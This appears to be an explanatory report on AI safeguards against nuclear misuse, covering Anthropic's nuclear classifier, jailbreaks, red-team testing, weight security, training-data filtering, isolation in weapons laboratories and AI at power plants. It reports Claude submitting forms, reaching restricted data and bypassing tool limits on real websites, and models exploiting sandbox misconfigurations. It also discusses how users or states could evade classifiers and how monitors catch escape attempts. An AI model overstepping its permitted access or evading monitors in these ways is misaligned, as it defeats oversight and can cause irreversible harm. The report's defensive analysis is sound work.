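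How much a second stage helps depends on how good the classifier is. Suppose the second stage correctly clears 95% of false alarms and keeps all the real detections. If the classifier produces 100 false alarms per million conversations, five are left beside nine or ten real cases, and a small team could look at each of them. If it produces 37,000, then 1,850 are left, and the team still has to search through them for the few real cases. The second stage also cannot recover a harmful conversation that the classifier never flagged.

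Group review takes time, so it suits monitoring better than blocking. Anthropic says its classifier can identify concerning queries in real time, but describes the classifier's use on live traffic as monitoring. Monitoring may detect a dangerous conversation only after the user has the answer, but it can still be useful because a weapons programme would need help many times over months or years.

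The same reasoning applies to monitoring only part of the traffic. Anthropic did not disclose the percentage, but suppose it was 10%, chosen at random. The classifier would detect any one harmful conversation less than 10% of the time. A user who had 20 such conversations would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if each conversation's chance of detection was independent of the others. The company's odds would be worse if the user phrased requests in a way the classifier reliably missed, or spread them over many accounts.

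Anthropic has reported that, in live use, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that its own red teamers sent to Claude during routine tests. The red teamers did not know that the classifier was running, so it worked outside the original test, on prompts that its builders had not written for it. This is not evidence that the classifier has ever caught a real proliferator, and Anthropic has not claimed that it has.

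### The layers around the classifier

The classifier is one of several layers. The layer closest to the user is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This blocks most casual attempts, and it stopped most of the experts' prompts in OpenAI's test of o3-mini. But users can sometimes get round a refusal with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic is most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. A separate classifier helps because a prompt that gets past the model's training will not necessarily get past a second system.

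Anthropic has published more about its general misuse filters than about its nuclear one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained from written rules about what is allowed. On 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations, the filters raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures come from real traffic, so they are more informative about false alarms than a result of no false alarms on 81 invented prompts, although they are not specific to nuclear weapons. At that rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals, presumably nearly all mistaken.

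A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four versions of the system, including one with two stages. In the first stage, a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal signals, checks every exchange. If it finds something suspicious, a stronger second check combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together. Red teamers attacked all four versions, and the researchers counted the serious weaknesses found per thousand queries. The two-stage design with the probe was the most robust and used the least computation, and the researchers considered its refusal rate in the first week of live use acceptable. So a two-stage filter can also work fast enough to block answers when its second stage examines one exchange more closely without waiting for others.

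The safeguards plan also includes more powerful classifiers that work more slowly, running offline to search for successful and attempted jailbreaks. If they find a user who keeps trying, a company can warn the user, restrict or close the account, and in a serious case alert the authorities. Closing an account stops an amateur for longer than it stops a government, which can open new accounts under different names.

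Some people need answers that a filter would block, so the plan also gives certain users models without these restrictions. A nuclear version of this *vetted access* might cover a reactor operator or a safeguards laboratory, once the provider had checked who they were and what they needed. But vetted accounts would become targets, because anyone who steals one or recruits its owner can get past the filter without a jailbreak.

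Companies also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Public *bug bounties*, which reward people who report a flaw, bring in many reports from people with different skills, while specialist teams look for subtler problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work of two government teams, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them unfinished filters, models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, internal documents, and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic responded by patching some parts of the system and redesigning others. That much access makes the test harder on the safeguards than most real attacks. This is the right way to look for flaws, but the number found is a poor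 measure of how often ordinary misusers succeed.

Neither method is easy to apply to nuclear weapons. A bounty for defeating the nuclear classifier would pay strangers to extract weapons information from Claude, and Anthropic could not fully check what they found. The two government teams tested Anthropic's general filters, so their findings do not establish how well the nuclear classifier would withstand the same testing. The NNSA is the obvious candidate to test the classifier by attacking it.

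Several layers are better than one, but multiplying their error rates would exaggerate the benefit. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the misses overlap, because a request disguised well enough to get past one layer is more likely to get past the next.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested common AI platforms and obtained what it considered viable attack plans, as reported in its *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. The investigators got past the safeguards of four major platforms, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Their scenarios were attacking the electrical grid and building an explosive. Neither was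 nuclear, so the result doesn't show that a nuclear classifier would have failed.

The grid scenario does point to a gap in what a nuclear classifier covers, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025 on theft and sabotage at nuclear sites. Its *Research Update* (2026) explains that much of the information that would help a thief or saboteur concerns guards, layouts, transport and computer networks, and is hard to separate from information about other infrastructure. A filter designed to detect weapons development could easily pass a question about a site's delivery schedule. Yet help with a theft could matter more than help with the physics to a would-be bomb-maker who is short of nuclear material.

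### What false alarms cost

Anthropic gives nuclear engineering coursework as an example of what an overcautious system might refuse. A student who cannot get an explanation of enrichment from Claude can open a textbook, so the loss is usually small. It could be larger for a reactor engineer diagnosing a fault, or for a physician, who may need to know quickly how a radioactive substance behaves in the body. Policy researchers are probably the most likely to be wrongly refused, because they write about the weapons themselves. An analyst estimating how soon a country could build a bomb asks many of the same questions as someone trying to build one.

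An error rate that looks trivial when averaged over a million conversations could still make the model unreliable for the few thousand people who work on preventing nuclear war or proliferation. For an analyst who has 500 conversations a year on nuclear subjects, the classifier would wrongly flag about 18 a year at the 3.7% limit, and one every 20 years at 0.01%.

The harm a mistaken flag does to an analyst depends on what happens next. If software reviews the conversation along with others and closes the case, the analyst never notices. If a member of staff reads it, the analyst loses some privacy, which could matter to someone working with confidential sources. A blocked answer wastes the analyst's time, and a closed account could mean losing months of work. These harms are a good reason for companies to block only when the classifier's confidence is very high, send doubtful conversations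 to the second stage, and let users appeal to a person.

Vetted access would spare many engineers and hospital physicians from the filter, because their employers can vouch for them. It would do less for students, freelance journalists, and researchers in countries that a US company is wary of. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote the *Progressive* article, was the kind of user such a filter would flag, and he would have struggled to get vetted.

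Excessive filtering can also harm security. Annoyed users can move to a model with weaker filters, or to one with public weights that they can run without a provider seeing their requests. If most of those who leave are harmless, this does little damage beyond the inconvenience, but some are analysts and engineers whose work makes nuclear weapons and reactors safer.

Monitoring with group review seems worthwhile despite the limited evidence, because users don't notice most of its mistakes. The case for automatically blocking all nuclear topics is much weaker. Justifying it would require a published false alarm rate from real conversations, preferably with a separate rate for nuclear students and professionals.

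### Whether other companies have followed

In August 2025 Anthropic said that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. This is plausible for the software, since a classifier that reads text can work regardless of which model wrote it. The indicators and the NNSA's time to check labels are scarcer, and only the government can provide them.

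There is no public sign that another company has adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account, but does not report any company using one to detect requests for nuclear weapons help. It also leaves open whether AI companies should be the ones to act, or whether the nuclear industry should reduce the amount of sensitive information it puts online. The Forum suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing models.

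Other companies may be using the method without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it releases material on this subject only after careful expert review, because publications about AI and nuclear threats could themselves be hazardous. That is a fair reason to keep indicators secret, but a poor one for concealing whether a company has a nuclear classifier. A proliferator would learn little from that disclosure beyond the fact that some providers are monitoring for such requests.

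Filters need to be widely adopted because a proliferator can choose between models. If Claude has a good filter and an equally capable rival has none, Claude's filter does more to protect Anthropic's reputation than to prevent proliferation. The benefit grows with each capable provider that adds a filter, but it would remain incomplete as long as strong models were available to download.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

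In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company's misuse classifiers had fallen behind its models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

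The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, separate from the release pause, though some coverage conflated the two. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, including safeguards and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.

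A company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own filters, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that they needed work. However, it was not obviously bad for business, as Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

A filter has to miss fewer harmful requests as the model behind it becomes more capable. Suppose a filter misses 5% of them. A miss does little harm if the model can only repeat a textbook, but if the model can work out why an enrichment machine keeps failing, a single miss may save a secret programme months. A test passed in 2025 on clear-cut prompts therefore cannot justify releasing a far more capable model.

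It is unclear how much of this applies to nuclear weapons. Amodei did not specify which classifiers fell short, or by how much. The essay's examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for nuclear weapons that a filter would have to meet. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access, and none of the three specialises in nuclear weapons. The nuclear classifier may have had nothing to do with the pause, or anyone checking the new models may not have tested it with the same care, and outsiders cannot tell which.

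## Model weights, training data and isolated computing

A company's filter does not apply to copies of the model that run on other people's computers. Those people may have stolen the weights or downloaded them after the developer published them.

Nuclear weapons laboratories also run commercial models on their own machines, with the developers' permission. Laboratory staff already know far more about weapons than such a model does, so uplift is a minor concern. The larger danger is that the model retains secrets from the laboratory and reveals them to an unauthorized person.

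### Guarding weights against theft

Training a leading model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a weapons programme could put ten million tokens through a stolen model for less than $50, though it would also need suitable hardware and the design of the network.

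A state with a secret enrichment programme might prefer stealing a model's weights to using an ordinary account, even one with no filter, because a stolen copy would keep its questions private. Questions sent to a provider would reveal what the state was building and where it was stuck, and the provider could pass them to the authorities.

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably two, in which outsiders irreversibly obtained one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. To help companies improve their security, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

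| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
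| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The main change at level 4 is that defenders stop trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. For example, they can physically limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the hardware limited each server to sending 100 kilobytes per second, copying the weights from one server would take about 230 days. Each server could still send about 17,000 words of answers per second, so customers might not notice the limit.

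Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. One possible reason for the disagreement is that an attacker who controlled 1,000 servers like the one in the example (whose figures are not RAND's) could, in principle, get all the data out in less than six hours. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the servers are separated from one another.

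There was much more agreement on *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while the processor is working on it, so that the machine's administrators cannot read it. RAND includes it in level 4, but judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. Level 4 also requires companies to ban unauthorised devices, test employees' integrity, vet investors and repeatedly try to steal their own weights. The most controversial measures were several of these that would make an AI company a less pleasant and productive place to work.

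RAND's experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought level 3 would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. So the levels are a reasonable way to compare companies, but weak evidence that a company at level 4 would survive a real attack. The levels are also based on what each class of attacker could do in 2024. AI models can now find and exploit unknown software flaws, which probably lets some groups carry out attacks that were beyond them then.

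RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for data centres at that level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extends RAND's framework to the techniques behind a model. It lists 44 ways of obtaining these techniques and defines five more security levels. Techniques are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A state with enough computing power could then train a similar model without stealing the weights.

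### What the companies have promised

RAND's security levels do not specify how dangerous a model must be to need a given level. Anthropic names level 4 at two of the thresholds in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the one for new chemical or biological weapons and the one for automated research, which could cover nuclear weapons work.

RAND's security level 4 (SL4) seems too low for models that could speed up nuclear weapons design. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends enough security that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND designed level 4 to stop those states' standard operations, of which they can run more than a hundred a year, and level 5 to stop their top-priority ones. Stealing a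 model that speeds up weapons design might well be a top priority. Austin Long thinks Russia and China are among the states that could gain most from AI in weapons design, and both have some of the world's best hackers.

Anthropic also recommends level 4 for the whole industry but does not commit to following it alone. Its own plan for models that automate research is to fund ambitious security projects and keep central logs of all critical AI development. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard. In May 2025 it narrowed the security part of that standard, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It argued that many people were more likely to get unfiltered access through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning is more convincing for threats from thousands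 of potential amateurs than for nuclear weapons, where the main worry is a few patient governments.

OpenAI lists its protections in its Frontier Governance Framework without naming a RAND level. It encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, logs that access, and by default restricts what running models can send out. Most of these measures appear in RAND's first three levels. But the list reveals little about how well OpenAI carries them out, and a thief could bypass them by stealing one forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server.

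### Weights that anyone can download

RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published the weights. The developer also cannot recall the model if someone later finds that it is good at something dangerous. Models with published weights are some months behind the best ones but still quite capable, as Chandra and colleagues' physics test showed.

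Anyone with the weights can also *fine-tune* the model, meaning train it further, to remove its refusals. Researchers therefore look for *tamper-resistant* safeguards, which are hard to remove. The most promising safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers used a multi-stage filter to remove text on biology that could help with weapons, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They were also resistant to attempts to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text (roughly 2,500 books). This was the largest attack the researchers tried,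 so a well-funded state might still succeed with a larger one.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant document or lets it search the web, because it can still read and reason about material that was removed from its training data. Fine-tuning tests do not measure this weakness.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, supports the basic finding in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at viral proteins but no worse at others. Performance on viral proteins fell more in the larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are larger still. The researchers also reviewed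 earlier experiments on language models and concluded that undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training.

In August 2025 Anthropic researchers described training models from scratch after a classifier had removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. On a test of harmful knowledge, the models' advantage over random guessing fell by a third, with no clear loss on harmless tasks. The result combines all four kinds of weapon, so the reduction for nuclear weapons alone may have been larger or smaller.

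### Would filtering work for nuclear knowledge?

Filtering training data may work less well for nuclear risks than for biological ones. A filter for viral proteins can follow a clear boundary, because a protein either comes from a virus or does not, but there is no such boundary between weapons work and civilian nuclear work. The same equipment can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs, and the same physics describes both. A filter broad enough to remove most of the material useful for weapons would also make the model worse for reactor engineers and safeguards inspectors.

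A model may also be able to work out what the filter removed. Much of nuclear weapons physics follows from ordinary physics and mathematics, whereas a virus has many features that nobody could deduce from general principles. The strongest models can already extend published calculations to new cases. To prevent a model from working out the filtered material, a developer would have to remove so much physics from the training data that the model would be of little use to scientists.

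Filtering could do more to limit practical knowledge. Nobody can derive from first principles why a particular seal fails or which manufacturing fault makes a machine vibrate, so a model can learn such things only from written accounts. A secret enrichment programme is also most likely to lack this kind of knowledge. If developers removed detailed engineering reports on enrichment but kept the general physics, a model could still teach students while being less useful to the programme's engineers. No published experiment has tested this, so the idea that filtering would help most here is a guess.

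Choosing what to remove from training data would be difficult, because developers without security clearances may overlook a seemingly unimportant materials paper that solves a problem for a weapons programme. The NNSA could help, as it did with the nuclear classifier. But a detailed list of public documents to remove would itself be dangerous, because it would show proliferators which documents are useful. The agency would probably have to run the filter itself, or give developers only general indicators.

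As a useful first experiment, a developer could train two small models, one without enrichment engineering in its training data, and have specialists with clearances compare them on weapons-related troubleshooting and on civilian reactor work. The specialists should repeat the comparison after fine-tuning and with documents supplied, because a state could do both. Until someone does this, the biology results justify trying the method, but not publishing a model on the assumption that it works.

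### Models inside weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories, by contrast, aim to combine AI with nuclear knowledge. By August 2025 Claude was available to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, according to Anthropic (2025). Livermore and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, are the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide a reasoning model for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that Livermore and a third weapons laboratory, Sandia, also use. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

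The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to combine AI with the department's supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Anthropic says its partnership in the programme could affect work at all 17 national laboratories, most of which do mainly unclassified science. The company hopes to supply agents, connect Claude to scientific instruments, and let it draw on fifty years of the department's research. Its announcement describes what Claude could do for the laboratories but not the security controls.

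What controls a laboratory needs depends on what the model can reach. A scientist who uses Claude to tidy up unclassified computer code needs little more than an ordinary company would. An agent that can search records of past weapons tests and run simulations needs much stronger protection, of several kinds:

- **Separate networks.** The laboratory runs the model on computers with no connection to the internet or to the developer. Staff bring in the weights and updates on inspected media, and nothing goes back out without a review.
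- **Compartments.** Even staff with the highest clearance may see only the information they need for their work. The department divides some weapons data into further categories, each with its own access rules. Before the model receives a document, separate software has to check whether the person asking may read it.
- **Logs.** The laboratory records every question, answer and action where neither the model nor its ordinary users can change the record. The reviewers need clearances too, because a log of weapons designers' questions would be a valuable prize for a spy.
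- **Limits on tools.** An agent gets only the tools its task requires. It might be able to read a set of files but not alter them, and need a person's approval before it starts an experiment or moves data.

Isolation prevents the developer from seeing when the model fails, fixing it quickly, or using its usual monitoring to detect misuse in the laboratory. The model also becomes outdated as outside versions improve. Managers will be under pressure to allow exceptions, such as a temporary connection for an urgent update. At level 5, RAND expects organisations to put security ahead of keeping the system available, for example by refusing such a connection.

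Isolating a commercial model in a laboratory does not stop thieves from stealing the developer's own copy. The laboratory's security matters more once staff there train the model on secret data, because the resulting weights exist nowhere else and contain information that no commercial copy does.

### When a model has learned secrets

A laboratory can give a model secret information by training it on secret documents, or by leaving the weights unchanged and having software fetch documents for each question. Fetching is much easier to control. The software retrieves only documents the user is cleared to see, and deletes them from the model's working memory when the session ends. If someone loses their clearance, the laboratory can remove their access by changing one permission.

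Training mixes the documents together in the weights, which don't record which document an answer came from. The laboratory can train the model not to repeat secrets to people without clearance, but such refusals will sometimes fail. If 10,000 scientists each asked 20 questions a day, and one answer in a million contained something the reader was not allowed to know, the laboratory would have a leak about every five days and might not notice.

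The safest rule is to protect the weights as strictly as the most restricted document in the training data, and to limit use of the model to people authorized to see all of that data. This gets expensive when information falls into several compartments. With four compartments, a laboratory would need to train 15 models (2⁴ − 1) to cover every combination of access. It would probably train one or two for small groups instead and rely on document retrieval for everyone else.

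The laboratory also needs a rule for new information, because an answer the model works out itself could count as Restricted Data even if it was in none of the documents. Software can flag likely cases, but an authorised person should check anything before it moves to a less protected network. If the model is trained by mistake on a more highly classified document, deleting the document would not help, because the weights may still contain what the model learned from it. The laboratory would have to keep the model at the higher classification or go back to an earlier version.

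### Why isolation has to be outside the model

Events at Anthropic in 2026 are evidence against relying on instructions to keep a well-behaved model away from certain files or networks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have. Claude submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

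Anthropic found minimal real-world effects and considered these cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. None of them involved nuclear weapons or a classified network. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This goes further than clearer instructions alone, because a model without a connection cannot submit a form on a real website, however it interprets its task.

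The same reasoning applies more strongly in a weapons laboratory, where one mistaken transfer could be irreversible. Even without bad intentions, an agent may cause such a transfer by bypassing a restriction to finish its task. The controls therefore have to work whatever the agent tries to do. The laboratory can leave out the network cable, use hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and run permission checks on a computer that the agent cannot alter.

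Software that monitors the model is useful as a second layer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like any classifier, it can miss things, so a laboratory should not make it the only barrier between an agent and the outside world.

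External barriers can also fail if staff set them up badly. Anthropic searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its *sandbox*, a closed test environment, to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited mistakes in how staff configured some sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. A laboratory should therefore have specialists attack its barriers before it gives an agent secret data, and again after every update, since a stronger model may find a mistake that the previous one missed.

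## Nuclear power plants and other civil facilities

Nuclear power plants rely heavily on automatic equipment. If the pressure in a reactor passes a fixed limit, the protection system inserts the control rods without waiting for an operator, and operators know when it will do so. An AI system that has learned from data is harder to predict, because nobody wrote a rule for each case it might meet. Regulators have to decide which of a plant's functions can depend on such a system. They also have to deal with attackers who use AI, including against plants that don't use AI themselves.

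### Sorting functions by their importance to safety

Designers list a plant's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and assign it a category that determines how strict the engineering must be. An international standard, IEC 61226, uses three categories:

| Category | Role | Typical example | Software standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principal role in preventing or limiting a serious accident | Automatic reactor shutdown | IEC 60880 |
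| B | Supporting role, such as stopping a disturbance from growing | Controls that keep the reactor within normal limits | IEC 62138 |
| C | Indirect role | Emergency communications | IEC 62138 |

Under the simpler American rules, equipment is "safety-related" if the plant relies on it in an accident to keep the coolant in, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit the release of radioactivity. The category depends on the equipment's function, so a pump that cools the core after a pipe breaks is safety-related, while a similar pump needed only in normal operation usually is not.

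In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The paper sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could cause and how much they do without human involvement. The regulators are most cautious about systems that rank high on both, such as AI that controls or protects a reactor, because people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, but it is the clearest public account of how these regulators think about AI.

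One of its examples shows how a low-ranking system can still affect safety. An AI tool analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then shuts itself down more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, so the protection system has to work more often than its designers intended. This could happen even if people approved every recommendation and the tool had nothing to do with the reactor.

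### Why a learned system is hard to qualify for the highest class

British designers usually claim that a top-class protection system will fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 of the times the plant needs it. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A simulator could run that many, but the tests would have to resemble real accidents, and there have been few to model them on. Retraining an AI protection system would also produce a new system, so the tests would have to start again.

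The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, so assessors do not rely on tests alone. They also trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and look for code that does anything else. A neural network has no lines of code that can be matched to requirements in this way. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC concluded that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems testing alone could not give any significant assurance of safety.

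Running several copies of the same AI model does not help much either. Protection systems often have four separate channels and shut the reactor down when any two call for it. If each channel independently failed 1% of the time, three or more would fail together and block a shutdown about four times in a million. But four copies of one trained model would tend to misread the same unusual event in the same way. In the worst case, they would always fail together, and the whole system would fail 1% of the time, about 2,500 times as often as with independent channels. The same weakness could affect every plant that bought the model.

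The regulators prefer to get safety from the equipment around the AI. A simple conventional device can limit which commands the AI can give. If every command the device lets through is safe, the AI cannot cause an accident by giving a bad one, no matter how it fails. This does not work when the danger is that the AI fails to act. If an AI is meant to shut down the reactor, the plant also needs a separate conventional system that will do so if the AI does not, and once the plant has that system, the AI adds little protection.

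Human supervision is a weaker substitute. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their instruments, which helps them notice when something is wrong, but they cannot do this with an opaque model. The regulators expect some operators to second-guess the model constantly and others to trust it too much (automation bias), which is more likely if it has been right for years.

### Where plants already use AI

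Nuclear plants use AI despite these obstacles, because most of the available uses have little to do with the protection system. In 2026, nearly all of the 94 American reactors had the chance to integrate AI into their operations, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). In August, the California company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an AI assistant it developed with nuclear-industry groups and tested in working plants.

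AI is well suited to searching plant documents, because plants hold enormous numbers of procedures, drawings and old reports, and an engineer can check an answer against the original. Maintenance tools check sensor readings for signs of wear, and inspection tools check images of welds for cracks, though a tool trained on one type of metal may miss flaws in another. At fuel facilities, a robot could handle radioactive material inside a sealed glove box. The regulators cite this as a case where AI could be worth a small risk of damage, because it would reduce workers' radiation dose.

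Operators can generally adopt such tools without a regulator approving the model. Wide use is therefore evidence that plants find AI convenient, but very weak evidence that it could pass a safety review.

In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides were ready for AI. The resulting report was published in October 2024. Nuclear Engineering International attributes it to the Southwest Research Institute, a research contractor. According to the NRC, the report found the regulatory framework generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas.

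The claim that existing rules are "generally sufficient" is more plausible for document search than for reactor control. American rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, but do not settle how much of that work an operator may hand over to software that chooses its own actions. An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) also thought the rules were flexible enough, but said it was harder to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them.

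Progress since then has been slow. Dennis (2025), *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presents an NRC working group's September 2025 recommendations on which guidance to develop. In November 2026 the NRC, which now calls AI "super intelligence", still described the 2024 review as a foundation for future work. There is no public sign that it has approved a learned system for a safety-related function. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of its wider reactor licensing rules, as reported in Patel (2026), *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

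The NRC has moved faster with its own use of AI. In June 2026 its deputy chief AI officer said the technology was shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The AI only advises human reviewers, but if they miss a design flaw because an AI summary left it out, every plant built to that design will have the flaw.

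The main international document is *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear work. It belongs to a series of technical reports that offer good practice and examples, rather than to the agency's safety standards, and national regulators are free to ignore it.

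### A pump-failure tool, first as advice and then as control

Suppose a plant installs an AI tool to predict failures in 20 large pumps, including the feedwater pumps, which supply water to make steam during normal operation. The tool reads vibration, temperature and flow, and learns which patterns precede a failure in each pump. At first it only alerts the maintenance staff. Two years later, the managers are pleased with the results and want the tool to automatically start a standby pump and stop the worn one.

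| | Advice to staff | Connected to control |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a prediction | An engineer has hours or days | Nobody checks before the pumps switch |
| Cost of a false alarm | An extra inspection | A needless switch, and possibly a reactor shutdown |
| Place in the network | On the office side, receiving copied data | Inside the protected control network |
| Retraining the model | A software update, with a check on past data | A change to the plant, with a new evaluation |
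| NRC approval in advance | Usually unnecessary | Depends on a formal evaluation |

The software is the same in both columns, but its mistakes have different effects. As an example with invented figures, suppose the tool makes one prediction per pump per hour, or about 175,000 a year, and 0.01% of them are false alarms. If the tool only gives advice, these lead to about 18 unnecessary inspections a year, which the plant may accept in order to catch real faults. If the tool has control, they lead to about 18 unnecessary switches. If one switch in 50 goes wrong and disturbs the water supply enough to shut down the reactor, the tool causes an extra shutdown about every three years and could make the plant less safe, even if it worked well as an adviser.

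Missed faults matter less in the first arrangement, as long as the plant keeps its ordinary alarms and scheduled inspections. If managers use the tool's good record to justify cutting these checks, the plant will depend on the tool in a way that no one formally approved, as in the regulators' turbine example.

Before connecting the tool, the company running the plant would have to evaluate the change under an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59. It could proceed without a licence amendment only if the change passed several tests. For example, the change must not raise the likelihood of certain malfunctions more than minimally, or make possible a type of accident not covered by the plant's safety analysis. Equipment that can affect the reactor's power may also be used only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. Operators can easily consent in advance to a fixed rule for starting a standby pump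 because they know when it will act, but they have consented to much less if they don't know when or why the tool will act.

A limiter built from conventional logic would help with most of this. It could keep the worn pump running until the standby pump was at full pressure, allow only one switch a day, and give the operator a button to cancel it. The worst the tool could then do by itself is switch pumps needlessly once a day, which is much easier to analyse than a neural network. The plant would also have to freeze the model and watch for *data drift*, where conditions move away from those in the training data, as they would if an old pump were replaced with a new design.

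If the tool controlled emergency cooling pumps, none of this would probably satisfy a regulator. Stopping a pump at the wrong moment could remove cooling during an accident, and the benefit would be only slightly less wear on machines that rarely run. For these pumps, the sensible choice is to have the tool only recommend actions.

### What the UK's network test found

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in.

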